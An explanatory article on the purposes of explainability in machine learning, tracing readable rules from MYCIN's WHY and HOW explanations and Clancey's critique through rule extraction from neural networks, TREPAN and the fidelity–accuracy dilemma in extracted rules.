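# What explainability is for in machine learning: readable rules, debugging, control and assurance

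## What does it mean to explain a classifier, and for whom?

Explainability, which researchers often call explainable AI (XAI), is the branch of machine learning concerned with making the outputs of trained models understandable to people. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". By this definition, whether a system is explainable depends on the audience. An engineer may need a detailed account of a loan decision to find a fault in the system, but the applicant may be unable to understand that account.

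### Why the makers may not know

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories, such as "approve" or "refuse". Its makers train it on past cases instead of writing the criteria themselves. They collect cases with the right answer attached (for a lender, old applications and whether the borrower repaid), choose a type of model, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors on those cases. They then test the model on cases they kept out of training.

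Developers choose a model's design and training conditions but typically not the values of its parameters, as Jessica Newman, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, notes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. An engineer can print every number in a large neural network, follow the arithmetic for one applicant, and still be unable to give her a reason for the decision. Such a model is called a black box because nobody can understand how it gets from input to output by reading it.

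Training also picks up any correlation that helps predict the labels. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2018) imagined a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier could learn to label every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out photographs. The colour orange would be a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) recall a real case, an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs. Test photographs from the same source carry the same tag, so a good test score doesn't rule out this kind of error.

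The difficulty has remained as models have improved. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, that researchers still lack a fundamental understanding of why AI models produce the outputs they do.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender's classifier refuses an applicant who has a monthly income of $2,800 and one recent missed payment. Her case illustrates four of the five kinds of explanation that matter most here. The fifth, concept-based explanation, is easier to illustrate with images.

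- A rule is an if-then statement that covers her case and others like it: if income is below $3,000 and the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
- A feature attribution is a score for each part of the input showing how much it contributed to the output. Income might have pushed strongly towards refusal, the missed payment less strongly, and her ten years in the same job slightly the other way. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, known as a saliency map.
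- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output: with $200 more income a month, the classifier would have approved her.
- A concept-based explanation describes the model in terms of ideas that people recognise and that are not themselves inputs. A classifier that labels a photograph "zebra" receives only pixels, but something inside it may respond to stripes.
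- An explanation by influential training examples points to the past cases that did most to produce the output, perhaps a group of earlier borrowers with similar incomes who defaulted.

These kinds of explanation differ a good deal in how well they are defined. A counterfactual is precisely defined as the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction, and a reader can check it by feeding the changed input back in. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, neither feature attribution nor "concept" has an agreed formal definition. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods, and the 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 different methods for it. Two methods can score the same applicant's features differently even when both are implemented correctly, because they measure slightly different things.

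An explanation can also be local, accounting for a single prediction, or global, describing how the model behaves overall. The refused applicant mostly needs a local explanation, while someone deciding whether the lender should use the classifier needs a global one. Building a global explanation from local ones is risky because, as Lipton warned, changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

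Explanations also differ in what they explain. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the questions *why did the system refuse me?* and *why am I not creditworthy?* Only the first is about the model. A classifier can predict default well from proxies unrelated to the causes of default, so even a perfect explanation of it would leave the second question unanswered. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) attributes much of the confusion in XAI research to papers that never settle whether they are explaining the prediction, the real-world outcome or some component inside the model.

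### Explained models and readable ones

A post hoc explanation is an account of a finished model produced by a separate method. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose decision logic a person can read directly. The standard example is a short rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. Explaining a decision then means pointing to that rule.

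The division between transparent models and those that need post hoc explanation is less sharp than it sounds. Lipton observed that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) could be less transparent than a compact neural network, since transparency in the strictest sense requires that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reject the division outright. They argue that as few as ten parameters make a model hard to analyse, and that the word "transparent" creates the illusion that a model is correct and free of bias. Moshkovitz and colleagues keep the distinction but include human-scale complexity in their definition of an interpretable model. This seems the better solution, because it excludes the thousand-line rule list while keeping a useful term. They also concede that many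 modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable equivalent, so post hoc methods are often the only option.

A particular risk of post hoc explanation is that it can misdescribe the model. Three terms help to describe this risk. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's output is correct. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explaining model gives the same output as the model it explains. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly describes what the model relies on.

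Suppose the lender's black box bases its decisions on income, and an analyst fits a simple rule that uses postcode instead. The rule agrees with the black box 95 times in 100 because low earners cluster in certain postcodes. It has high fidelity, but it is wrong about what the model relies on. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which is a question of accuracy.

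A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification distinguishes a rationale, the information on which a decision was actually based, from a justification, which is information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it was used. The draft counts an intelligible statement of either one as an explanation. Under this definition, a lender could explain refusing a loan by citing grounds its model never used.

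### Who asks, and what they want

Developers use explanations to test whether a model works, to debug it by finding where and why it goes wrong, and to improve the training data. They can cope with complicated output. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) distinguish developers from theorists, who study neural networks to advance the science and may have no product in mind.

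Operators work with a system that somebody else built. A loan officer or doctor, for example, must decide whether to act on a prediction, and may have to defend that decision to a manager or patient afterwards.

The people affected by a classifier often never see the system. A refused applicant may want to strengthen her next application, or to get the decision overturned by showing that it relied on a false premise. Either way, she needs a short explanation specific to her case.

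Regulators and auditors want evidence that a system meets legal and ethical standards, usually in formal documentation. Martens and colleagues note that this formality can conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an interview study in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. According to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, what a person wants an explanation for also depends on factors such as the urgency of the decision and its impact on the individual.

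In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues of people who use these methods, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug a model, and three mentioned compliance with regulations. Respondents could name several goals. These figures give only a rough idea of which goals are most common, because the sample is small and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. The respondents were also people who produce explanations, so their answers are weak evidence of what a refused applicant would ask for.

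### Two cultures

Biecek and Samek group these audiences into two camps, RED and BLUE. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. RED also stands for Research, Explore and Debug, and BLUE for responsiBle models, Legal issues, trUst and Ethics.

| | RED: model validation | BLUE: human values |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Model developers, AI researchers, other expert users | Lay users, such as customers and patients |
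| Moment of use | Mostly during training | Mostly once the model is making predictions in use |
| Desired qualities | Faithful to model and data; actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

Their example is a hypothetical model that estimates the risk of dying from Covid-19 and helps decide who gets a vaccine first. For BLUE purposes, a patient or doctor needs to see enough of its workings to trust it. For RED purposes, an expert wants to test and repair the model, and use it to learn about a disease that was then new.

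The two authors side with RED, which they argue research has neglected, and they subtitled their paper "Explain to Question not to Justify". They admit that some uses fit neither camp, but they defend having two camps rather than five or ten because, they say, people will remember two. They also recognize "purple" methods that serve both camps, and their main example is SHAP, a popular attribution method.

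The scheme is useful, but two of its placements are doubtful. It lists actionability, the extent to which an explanation enables a concrete decision or intervention, only in the RED column, yet the refused applicant needs it as much as any engineer does. A counterfactual that would require her to be younger is no use to her, even though it is faithful to the model. The scheme also splits oversight between the colours, with legal issues as a BLUE motive and the expert who audits a model as a RED reader. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), a governance paper that adopts the two colours, assigns compliance officers and institutional auditors to RED and keeps BLUE for public accountability and the ability to contest decisions. Anyone judging whether a system is fit to deploy therefore belongs partly to both groups.

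### Control and agency

Newman's Brookings commentary sorts the goals by professional domain instead of by reader. She used a 2018 survey published by the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, for engineering. She used an overview of the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, for deployment, and a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, for governance. Assurance, meaning confidence justified by evidence that a system is fit for a stated use, is a goal in all three domains. Engineers also stress control over the system and expect to keep improving it. People deploying a system want users to be able to anticipate how it will behave and work alongside it. Governance bodies stress human agency, meaning that individuals keep some say in decisions made about them.

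The sources differ a little less than this contrast suggests, because the Royal Society briefing also lists helping developers to understand a system and assess its vulnerabilities, which Newman counts as engineering. Her example of control is visibility into flaws, which is closer to debugging. Control is the ability to change or constrain what a model does, with predictable results, and an engineer who sees a flaw clearly may still be unable to remove it.

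Newman also cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainable AI. Most used it internally to support their own engineers, chiefly as a sanity check on models. Biecek and Samek, by contrast, complained that recent surveys of the research literature dwell on users, trust and rights. Researchers may write about the public even though companies mostly use explanations internally. One reason, Biecek and Samek suggest, is that a tool that produces better models is a competitive advantage, so its owner may not publish it.

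Preece and colleagues suggested that one explanation might serve all these ends if it came in linked layers that each reader could unpack as needed. For a wildlife classifier that labels an image "gorilla", the bottom layer would be a saliency map tied to the model's internal state, for developers. The middle layer would describe the gorilla features that the map picks out. The top layer, for users and ethicists, would hold counterfactual examples showing that the classifier does not label pictures of humans as gorillas. They offered no experiment to support the proposal, and it assumes that the layers can be combined without harm, which may not hold in lending. Martens and colleagues observe that telling an applicant she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000 also reveals the bank's proprietary threshold, so the bank has a reason to withhold the explanation that helps her most.

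## How did readable rules become the model of an explanation?

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It is a precedent for the hope that a single explanation could serve several kinds of reader. MYCIN was an expert system, which means its makers wrote down what specialists told them instead of training a model on past cases. By the end of the decade it had about 450 if-then rules, and its explanations were those rules printed in English.

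### Reasoning backwards from a goal

A laboratory needed a day or two, sometimes longer, to identify the bacteria in a patient's blood, so doctors often had to choose a treatment before the result came back. The MYCIN program used a doctor's answers to questions about the patient to infer which organisms were likely responsible, then recommended drugs.

MYCIN reasoned mainly by backward chaining. The program began with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and collected every rule with a conclusion about that goal. To check whether a rule applied, it treated each of the rule's conditions as a new goal and collected the rules for that goal in turn. When it needed a fact that its rules couldn't supply, it prompted the doctor for it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* contrasts this with forward chaining, in which a program starts from the known data and draws whatever conclusions follow.

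Rule 9 is typical. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The rating, called a certainty factor, records how strongly the people who wrote the rule would believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held.

### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a programmer's tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's designers, added a command called RULE so that he could see which rule had prompted each of MYCIN's questions. The rule appeared in LISP, the programming language the team used. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's history of this work, members agreed at their weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. They wrote a translator, which turned the debugging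 aid into an explanation for users.

The rules were easy to translate into English because they were uniform. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe 60 building blocks that rule writers combined to make every rule. Each block had an English template with blanks for the program to fill in, so nobody had to write a separate explanation for a new rule.

In 1973, the year of MYCIN's first journal article, Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay about a program that advised on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions using decision analysis, a formal method of choosing between actions, but Gorry thought the method too narrow to be the sole basis for advising clinicians. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to explain its actions in terms they understood and show each step and fact it had used,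 so that they could correct any that were wrong. The MYCIN team later called the essay a landmark and admitted that their RULE command didn't meet its criteria. Gorry had been writing about experts who help to build a program, but the team also wanted explanations for doctors who would only use it.

Over the next two years Randall Davis, who had joined the project, turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW. Both relied on a history tree, which recorded every goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried, and why each failed rule had failed. When the doctor answered a question by typing WHY, the program displayed the goal that the question served and the rule connecting the two. Each further WHY moved up to the next goal, until the top of the tree. HOW went down the tree and showed how the program had established a particular fact, either by giving a rule or by reminding the doctor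 that he or she had supplied the fact ("You said so", with the number of the question).

### A consultation on steroids and meningitis

William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, used one consultation to show both what these commands could do and what they couldn't. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, prints the exchange. The patient, J. Smith, has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Question 23 asks whether J. Smith is a "compromised host", meaning a patient whose defences against infection are weak. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY three times, and each reply displays one rule:

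1. Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids (drugs that weaken the immune response).
3. Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

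The chain starts, at the bottom, with MYCIN's goal, which is to find the organism causing the meningitis. Rule 543 could help, and the program has already established its first three conditions, but it still needs information about steroids. Rule 395 could rule steroids out if the patient is not immunosuppressed. Rule 343 could establish that the patient is not immunosuppressed if the patient is not a compromised host, so MYCIN asks in Question 23 whether the patient is one.

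The doctor answers no. Rule 343 now yields "not immunosuppressed", Rule 395 yields "no corticosteroids", and Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition. MYCIN has ruled out steroids without asking about them. After the consultation the doctor can ask whether the program considered steroids, and the replies lead back from Rule 543 through Rule 395 to Question 23. A doctor who forgot that the patient was taking steroids when answering no could find the mistake this way.

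Such a trace was valuable because it showed the rules the program had just run. Unlike the postcode rule in the lender example, it could not attribute the decision to something the program had not used. MYCIN had this benefit from the start because people had written its rules. Later researchers have tried to get the same benefit for trained models by extracting rules from neural networks or learning rule lists from data.

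Wallis and Shortliffe observe in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that MYCIN's replies accurately described only part of its reasoning. To see all of it, a user had to call up every rule involved. About a fifth of the rules drew some conclusion in a typical case, so the user would have to read about 90 rules.

The numbers were also harder to interpret than the words. As Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a certainty factor could reflect how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, as well as how likely the diagnosis was. A 0.4 beside *E. coli* looks like a probability, and the trace gave a doctor no way to separate the two meanings.

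### Correcting the program

Davis built a second program, TEIRESIAS, which went further towards what Gorry had asked for. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session in which MYCIN has diagnosed a blood infection and named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other organisms are missing. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which led MYCIN to *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert accepts the rule but replies that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS then lists two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert finds no fault with either rule, so the knowledge base must be missing one.

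The expert types a rule in English, which becomes Rule 383. He corrects TEIRESIAS's garbled first interpretation and accepts its suggestion to add a condition that similar rules usually contain. When TEIRESIAS reruns the case, all three errors disappear, because the category, once known, blocks Rule 184 and lets another rule find the two missing organisms.

The explanation gives the expert control as well as help with debugging. It consists of working parts of the program, so the expert can change one and see the result at once. The session was an easy demonstration, however, because Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule and, according to the log, also wrote the replacement. He assumed that the program's way of chaining rules was sound, and that a brief account of it would be enough for a medical expert who knew nothing about programming. But by 1982 Clancey was reporting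 that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify.

### What explanations were supposed to achieve

In 1980 the team set out to learn what doctors would demand of a computer consultant. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, by Teach and Shortliffe, reports the answers of 146 physicians, although the team's own history puts the number at 200. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not registered, and they made up 41 per cent of those who were sent the questionnaire by post.

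The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe inferred that doctors would accept a program as fallible as a human expert if it could also discuss its advice like one, not that accuracy was unimportant.

They also concluded that physicians would reject a dogmatic system however accurate it was, which is more than the survey can support. It recorded what doctors said they wanted, and 46 per cent of them had no experience with computers. MYCIN never entered clinical use, so the team couldn't compare these wishes with what doctors did in practice. The sample also came largely from around one medical centre. The questionnaire item on whether a system should be able to explain its decisions didn't specify what would count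 as an explanation. A doctor who strongly agreed may have been thinking of the medical reasons a colleague would give, which WHY and HOW didn't supply.

By 1984 the team had five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself:

- understanding, because builders have to maintain the system and users have to use it effectively
- debugging, because builders add knowledge piece by piece and need to see what the program does with it
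- education, because people who learn something from a system are likely to use it again
- acceptance, because potential users and managers who find its reasoning sensible on test cases are more likely to trust it on new ones
- persuasion, because a doctor bears moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice and may need convincing that it is right

The team thought all five purposes needed much the same thing, a view into the rules and the line of reasoning. But their requirements differ. An explanation that misreports the program's reasoning is useless for debugging but might still persuade a doctor. A perfectly accurate trace may teach a student very little, and MYCIN's explanations fell short most clearly in teaching.

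### What students could not learn from the rules

Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students what MYCIN's experts knew. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how the student acted as the consultant on a real case, asking for data and proposing diagnoses, while GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. The rules seemed to be ready-made teaching material, but Clancey was surprised by "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". His evidence came from closely analyzing the rules, not from measuring what students learned.

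The tetracycline rule shows the first problem. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in 1975 he understood every word of the rule, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," but couldn't see why it was correct. The rule is correct because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. None of this was in MYCIN, so asking WHY could only bring up the rule again.

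Clancey called the missing reasons the rule's justification, or support knowledge. Some rules need hardly any, because they follow from definitions or rest on common knowledge, like the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. A rule based on cause and effect needs more, because the student has to know something about the process behind it.

A program can give the right advice without the steps that lead from a child's age to the advice against tetracycline, because those steps are the same for every child. The experts had not been hiding them. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively.

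The justification matters most when someone needs to break the rule. A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains teeth, and that an infection may kill the child, can decide to prescribe it anyway. MYCIN's explanation would not help a doctor make that decision, even though it reported exactly what the program had done.

It's hard to say how much justification is enough, because one can always ask for another level of detail. If one keeps asking, the tetracycline explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already know. The tetracycline explanation can stop at stained teeth, since people already know why they are undesirable. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted the detail to the user. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program left out concepts that were too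 simple or too complex for them. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told only that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones.

Even a false justification can be useful for teaching. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this story, but it still helped students recall the rule. It would be a poor guide to when the rule might fail.

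### Strategy hidden in the order of clauses

The second problem is that MYCIN could print the four conditions of Rule 543 but could not explain why meningitis came before bacterial infection. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it did in MYCIN, because the program took the conditions in turn and each could set off its own series of questions. Rule 543 puts meningitis first, then bacterial infection, and only then steroids, so the program narrowed down the type of disease before it checked what might have made the patient vulnerable. That is a reasonable plan for a diagnosis, and a teacher would want to tell students about it.

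Rule 535, which links alcoholism to particular bacteria, opens with the same three conditions, then adds that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition only to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks. In the English translation, the age condition looks just like medical evidence, and a student could easily conclude that being over 17 makes this kind of infection more likely.

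The order of the rules themselves had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. Alcoholism came up before steroids, for example, only because its rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A trace showed the experts' plan and these accidents of numbering in the same form, so a student could not tell them apart.

Clancey also found that MYCIN lacked what he called structural knowledge, the classifications that doctors use to organise findings and diseases. Its knowledge base contained no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

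Clancey doubted that adding the missing causal steps to the rules would work. Many of the steps can't be observed. Doctors usually infer the route an organism took through the body from the diagnosis, so a program that tried to establish the route first would reverse the order in which they reason. Experts go straight from findings to likely causes and fall back on the underlying theory when something doesn't fit. Clancey concluded that it might be impossible for one set of rules to be both an efficient method of diagnosis and a model of disease. The justifications would have to be kept alongside the rules, but they would then lack the trace's main advantage, because the program would not have used them to reach its decision.

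Strategy and structure were easier to add to the program. Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical rules separate from general instructions for using them, such as pursuing any unusual causes of a disease. A separate classification of diseases identified which causes were unusual. The reconstruction took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who had to help work out what each clause was for. It also made explanation harder. According to the team's history, translating NEOMYCIN's rules into English was no longer enough to produce a useful explanation, because so much of the system's behaviour came from general instructions that did not mention the case.

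### Justifications as design rationales

In 1993, Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he no longer treated a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why people built the model as they did. People can produce any number of rationales for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He argued that the useful ones identify what was wrong with the previous version in practice.

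TEIRESIAS had already collected similar notes. It required anyone adding a rule to give a reason, because experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by older rules that seemed to make no sense. The note for Rule 383 records that MYCIN had failed to determine the organism's category and had therefore misapplied Rule 184. A later maintainer can learn from this note what the rule was meant to fix, but it provides no evidence that the rule is medically sound.

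The same is true of the more satisfying explanation of the tetracycline rule. Knowing about the teeth helps a doctor understand why somebody wrote the rule and when to override it, but it can't settle whether eight is the right age, which depends on facts about patients. Clancey had also come to think that students needed to learn where a model like MYCIN stops fitting medical practice. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give them the program, challenge them to find new cases in the clinic where it failed, and have them explain why.

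## What should rules taken from a trained model be faithful to?

Unlike MYCIN, a neural network has no rules to print. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers on the connections between its units. In 1988 Gallant described an expert system that used a neural network as its knowledge base, and he supplied a routine that produced if-then rules to explain the system's conclusions. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) identifies this routine as the origin of rule extraction, the field that tries to derive readable rules from trained models.

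Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into an output. Layers of hidden units usually sit between the inputs and the final output. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains why reading the weights doesn't help much to understand a network. A typical network of the time already had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, so no single weight shows what that input does. Hidden units often don't match any idea a person would recognise, because the network may spread one feature over many units and use each unit for many features.

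A network without hidden units is much easier to translate. Craven's example has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its output is "yes" when the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. Suppose a lender used this network to approve loans, and the inputs were a steady income (6), savings (4), a long-held job (4), a landline telephone (0) and a missed payment (−4). Three rules then cover every approval:

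- steady income, savings and a long-held job
- steady income, savings and no missed payment
- steady income, a long-held job and no missed payment

The second rule guarantees approval. Income and savings give a score of 10, a long-held job could only raise it, and the telephone makes no difference. The condition about missed payments has to stay in the rule, because without it the score could drop to 6.

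Finding such rules means searching through the possible ones. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. That is 243 for this network and about 3.5 billion for one with 20 inputs. Early programs reduced the search by limiting how many conditions a rule could have.

### Three classes and four criteria

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the methods by how much of the network's internals each one uses.

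- Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that link inputs to outputs.
- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that reproduce its outputs.
- Eclectic methods mix the two. One of them, DEDEC, uses the weights to rank the inputs, then extracts rules that link the important inputs directly to the output.

Decompositional methods have the advantage of using the network's internal structure. But most of them treat each hidden unit as either on or off, and Craven points out that units in trained networks often take values in between. The rule sets also tend to grow with the number of units, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Pedagogical methods avoid both problems and work on almost any classifier. However, they rely only on the model's behaviour, so they can produce rules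 like the postcode one, which agreed with the lender's black box without using the same information.

The survey also proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify new cases in the same way. Comprehensibility, in practice, means the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

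The size of a rule set is a poor measure of whether people can understand it. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) describes rules taken from a classifier that identified who wrote business news articles. One rule attributes an article to the target author if "interest" doesn't appear, "percent" scores above 0.079 and "product" scores no more than 0.086, where the scores reflect how the article uses each word. Diederich rates the quality of the set as high because it has only seven rules and 17 conditions, but he also observes that rules built from isolated words mean little to a human reader. A person could apply this rule by hand without learning what distinguishes the author's writing.

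Diederich, who co-wrote the 1995 survey, lists the reasons it gave for extracting rules. Users need explanations, and safety-critical applications need models whose internal states people can inspect. Engineers may want to compare the rules with a specification, which he calls about halfway to verifying the software. An experienced user might foresee where the model will fail, and a scientist might find a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. The four criteria don't distinguish between the scientist, who wants rules that are true of the world, and the engineer, who wants rules that are true of the model, including its mistakes.

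### How TREPAN copies a network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that grows a decision tree to imitate a network. They call the network an oracle because TREPAN can query it for the classes of as many cases as needed.

1. TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs. From this point on, the network's answer counts as correct even where it is wrong.
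2. It starts with a tree of one node, which puts every case in the same class.
3. It picks the node where more detail could do most for fidelity, using the score *f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))*. Here *reach(n)* is the share of cases that arrive at node *n*, and *fidelity(n)* is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
4. It chooses a test that divides the cases at that node. If too few training examples reach the node, TREPAN makes up new cases that satisfy all the tests above it and has the network classify them.
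5. It stops dividing a node once it is almost certain that the network puts every case there in one class. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 95 per cent of them. The node's score is the share of cases that reach it times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree, or 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Another node gets 10 per cent of cases, but the tree agrees on only 60 per cent of them, so its score is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. TREPAN expands the second node first because its score is higher. Since TREPAN always makes the most useful addition next, a user who stops it early still gets a reasonable summary.

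An ordinary decision-tree algorithm has fewer examples to work with at each level down, so it often chooses the lowest tests badly. TREPAN solves this by adding made-up cases, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing any test. Its tests can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which often replaces several ordinary branches.

How TREPAN makes up these cases affects what the tree is faithful to. It draws each feature's value according to how common that value is in the training data, so the tree concentrates on matching the network on the kinds of case that actually occur. Craven chose this over sampling every combination of inputs equally because a small tree probably can't match the network everywhere. Drawing each value separately ignores connections between features, so TREPAN could produce an applicant aged 19 with 30 years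 in the same job. The version in Craven's thesis partly corrects for this by recalculating the frequencies lower down the tree, from the examples that get that far.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees directly from the data. Two of the datasets involved recognising regions of DNA: promoters, which help start the reading of a gene, and sections that code for proteins.

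| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also compact, with 9 to 12 internal nodes on average, against 155 for C4.5 on the protein-coding data. But a single TREPAN test can contain several conditions, and C4.5's trees had fewer conditions in total on three of the four datasets. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and didn't ask anybody to read the trees.

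Oddly, the tree for the promoter task agreed with the true labels more often (87.6 per cent of test cases) than with the network (85.7 per cent). Whether that counts as a success depends on what the tree is for.

### The fidelity–accuracy dilemma

Zhou had the same difficulty with one of his own algorithms. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and he couldn't choose between them using the four criteria.

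For a case *x*, let *h(x)* be the correct class, *f_N(x)* the network's output and *f_R(x)* the output of the rules. Zhou defines the two measures over a set of test cases:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[*f_R(x)* ≠ *f_N(x)*]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[*f_R(x)* ≠ *h(x)*]

When the network gets a case wrong, the rules can't both match the network and give the correct answer. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so any more accurate rules must sometimes disagree with it. Zhou calls this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. Several earlier researchers had reported that extracted rules generalised better than the networks they came from, and he warns that increasing the fidelity of such rules could make them worse.

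To illustrate the conflict, suppose a network predicts whether each of 100 loan applicants will repay or default, and it is right about 90 of them. Rule set A differs from the network on two applicants, both of whom the network classified correctly. Rule set B corrects six of the network's ten errors and makes three new ones.

| | Network | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors corrected | – | 0 | 6 |
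| New errors | – | 2 | 3 |
| Cases that differ from the network | – | 2 | 9 |
| Fidelity | – | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Correct cases | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

With only two classes, every disagreement between the rules and the model either corrects one of the model's errors or adds a new one. Both lower fidelity by the same amount, but a correction raises accuracy and a new error lowers it.

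If the lender wants a good classifier that its staff can read, B is better because it makes seven mistakes where A makes 12. The lender could stop using the network, and then it wouldn't matter how well B had imitated it.

If the lender plans to keep the network and wants to understand it, A is better. A reproduces all ten of the network's errors, so an analyst who studies A may find out what goes wrong. B would mislead the analyst about nine applicants. It is right about six whom the network misclassifies and wrong about three whom the network classifies correctly. B's higher accuracy is a drawback here because it hides faults in the model that makes the decisions.

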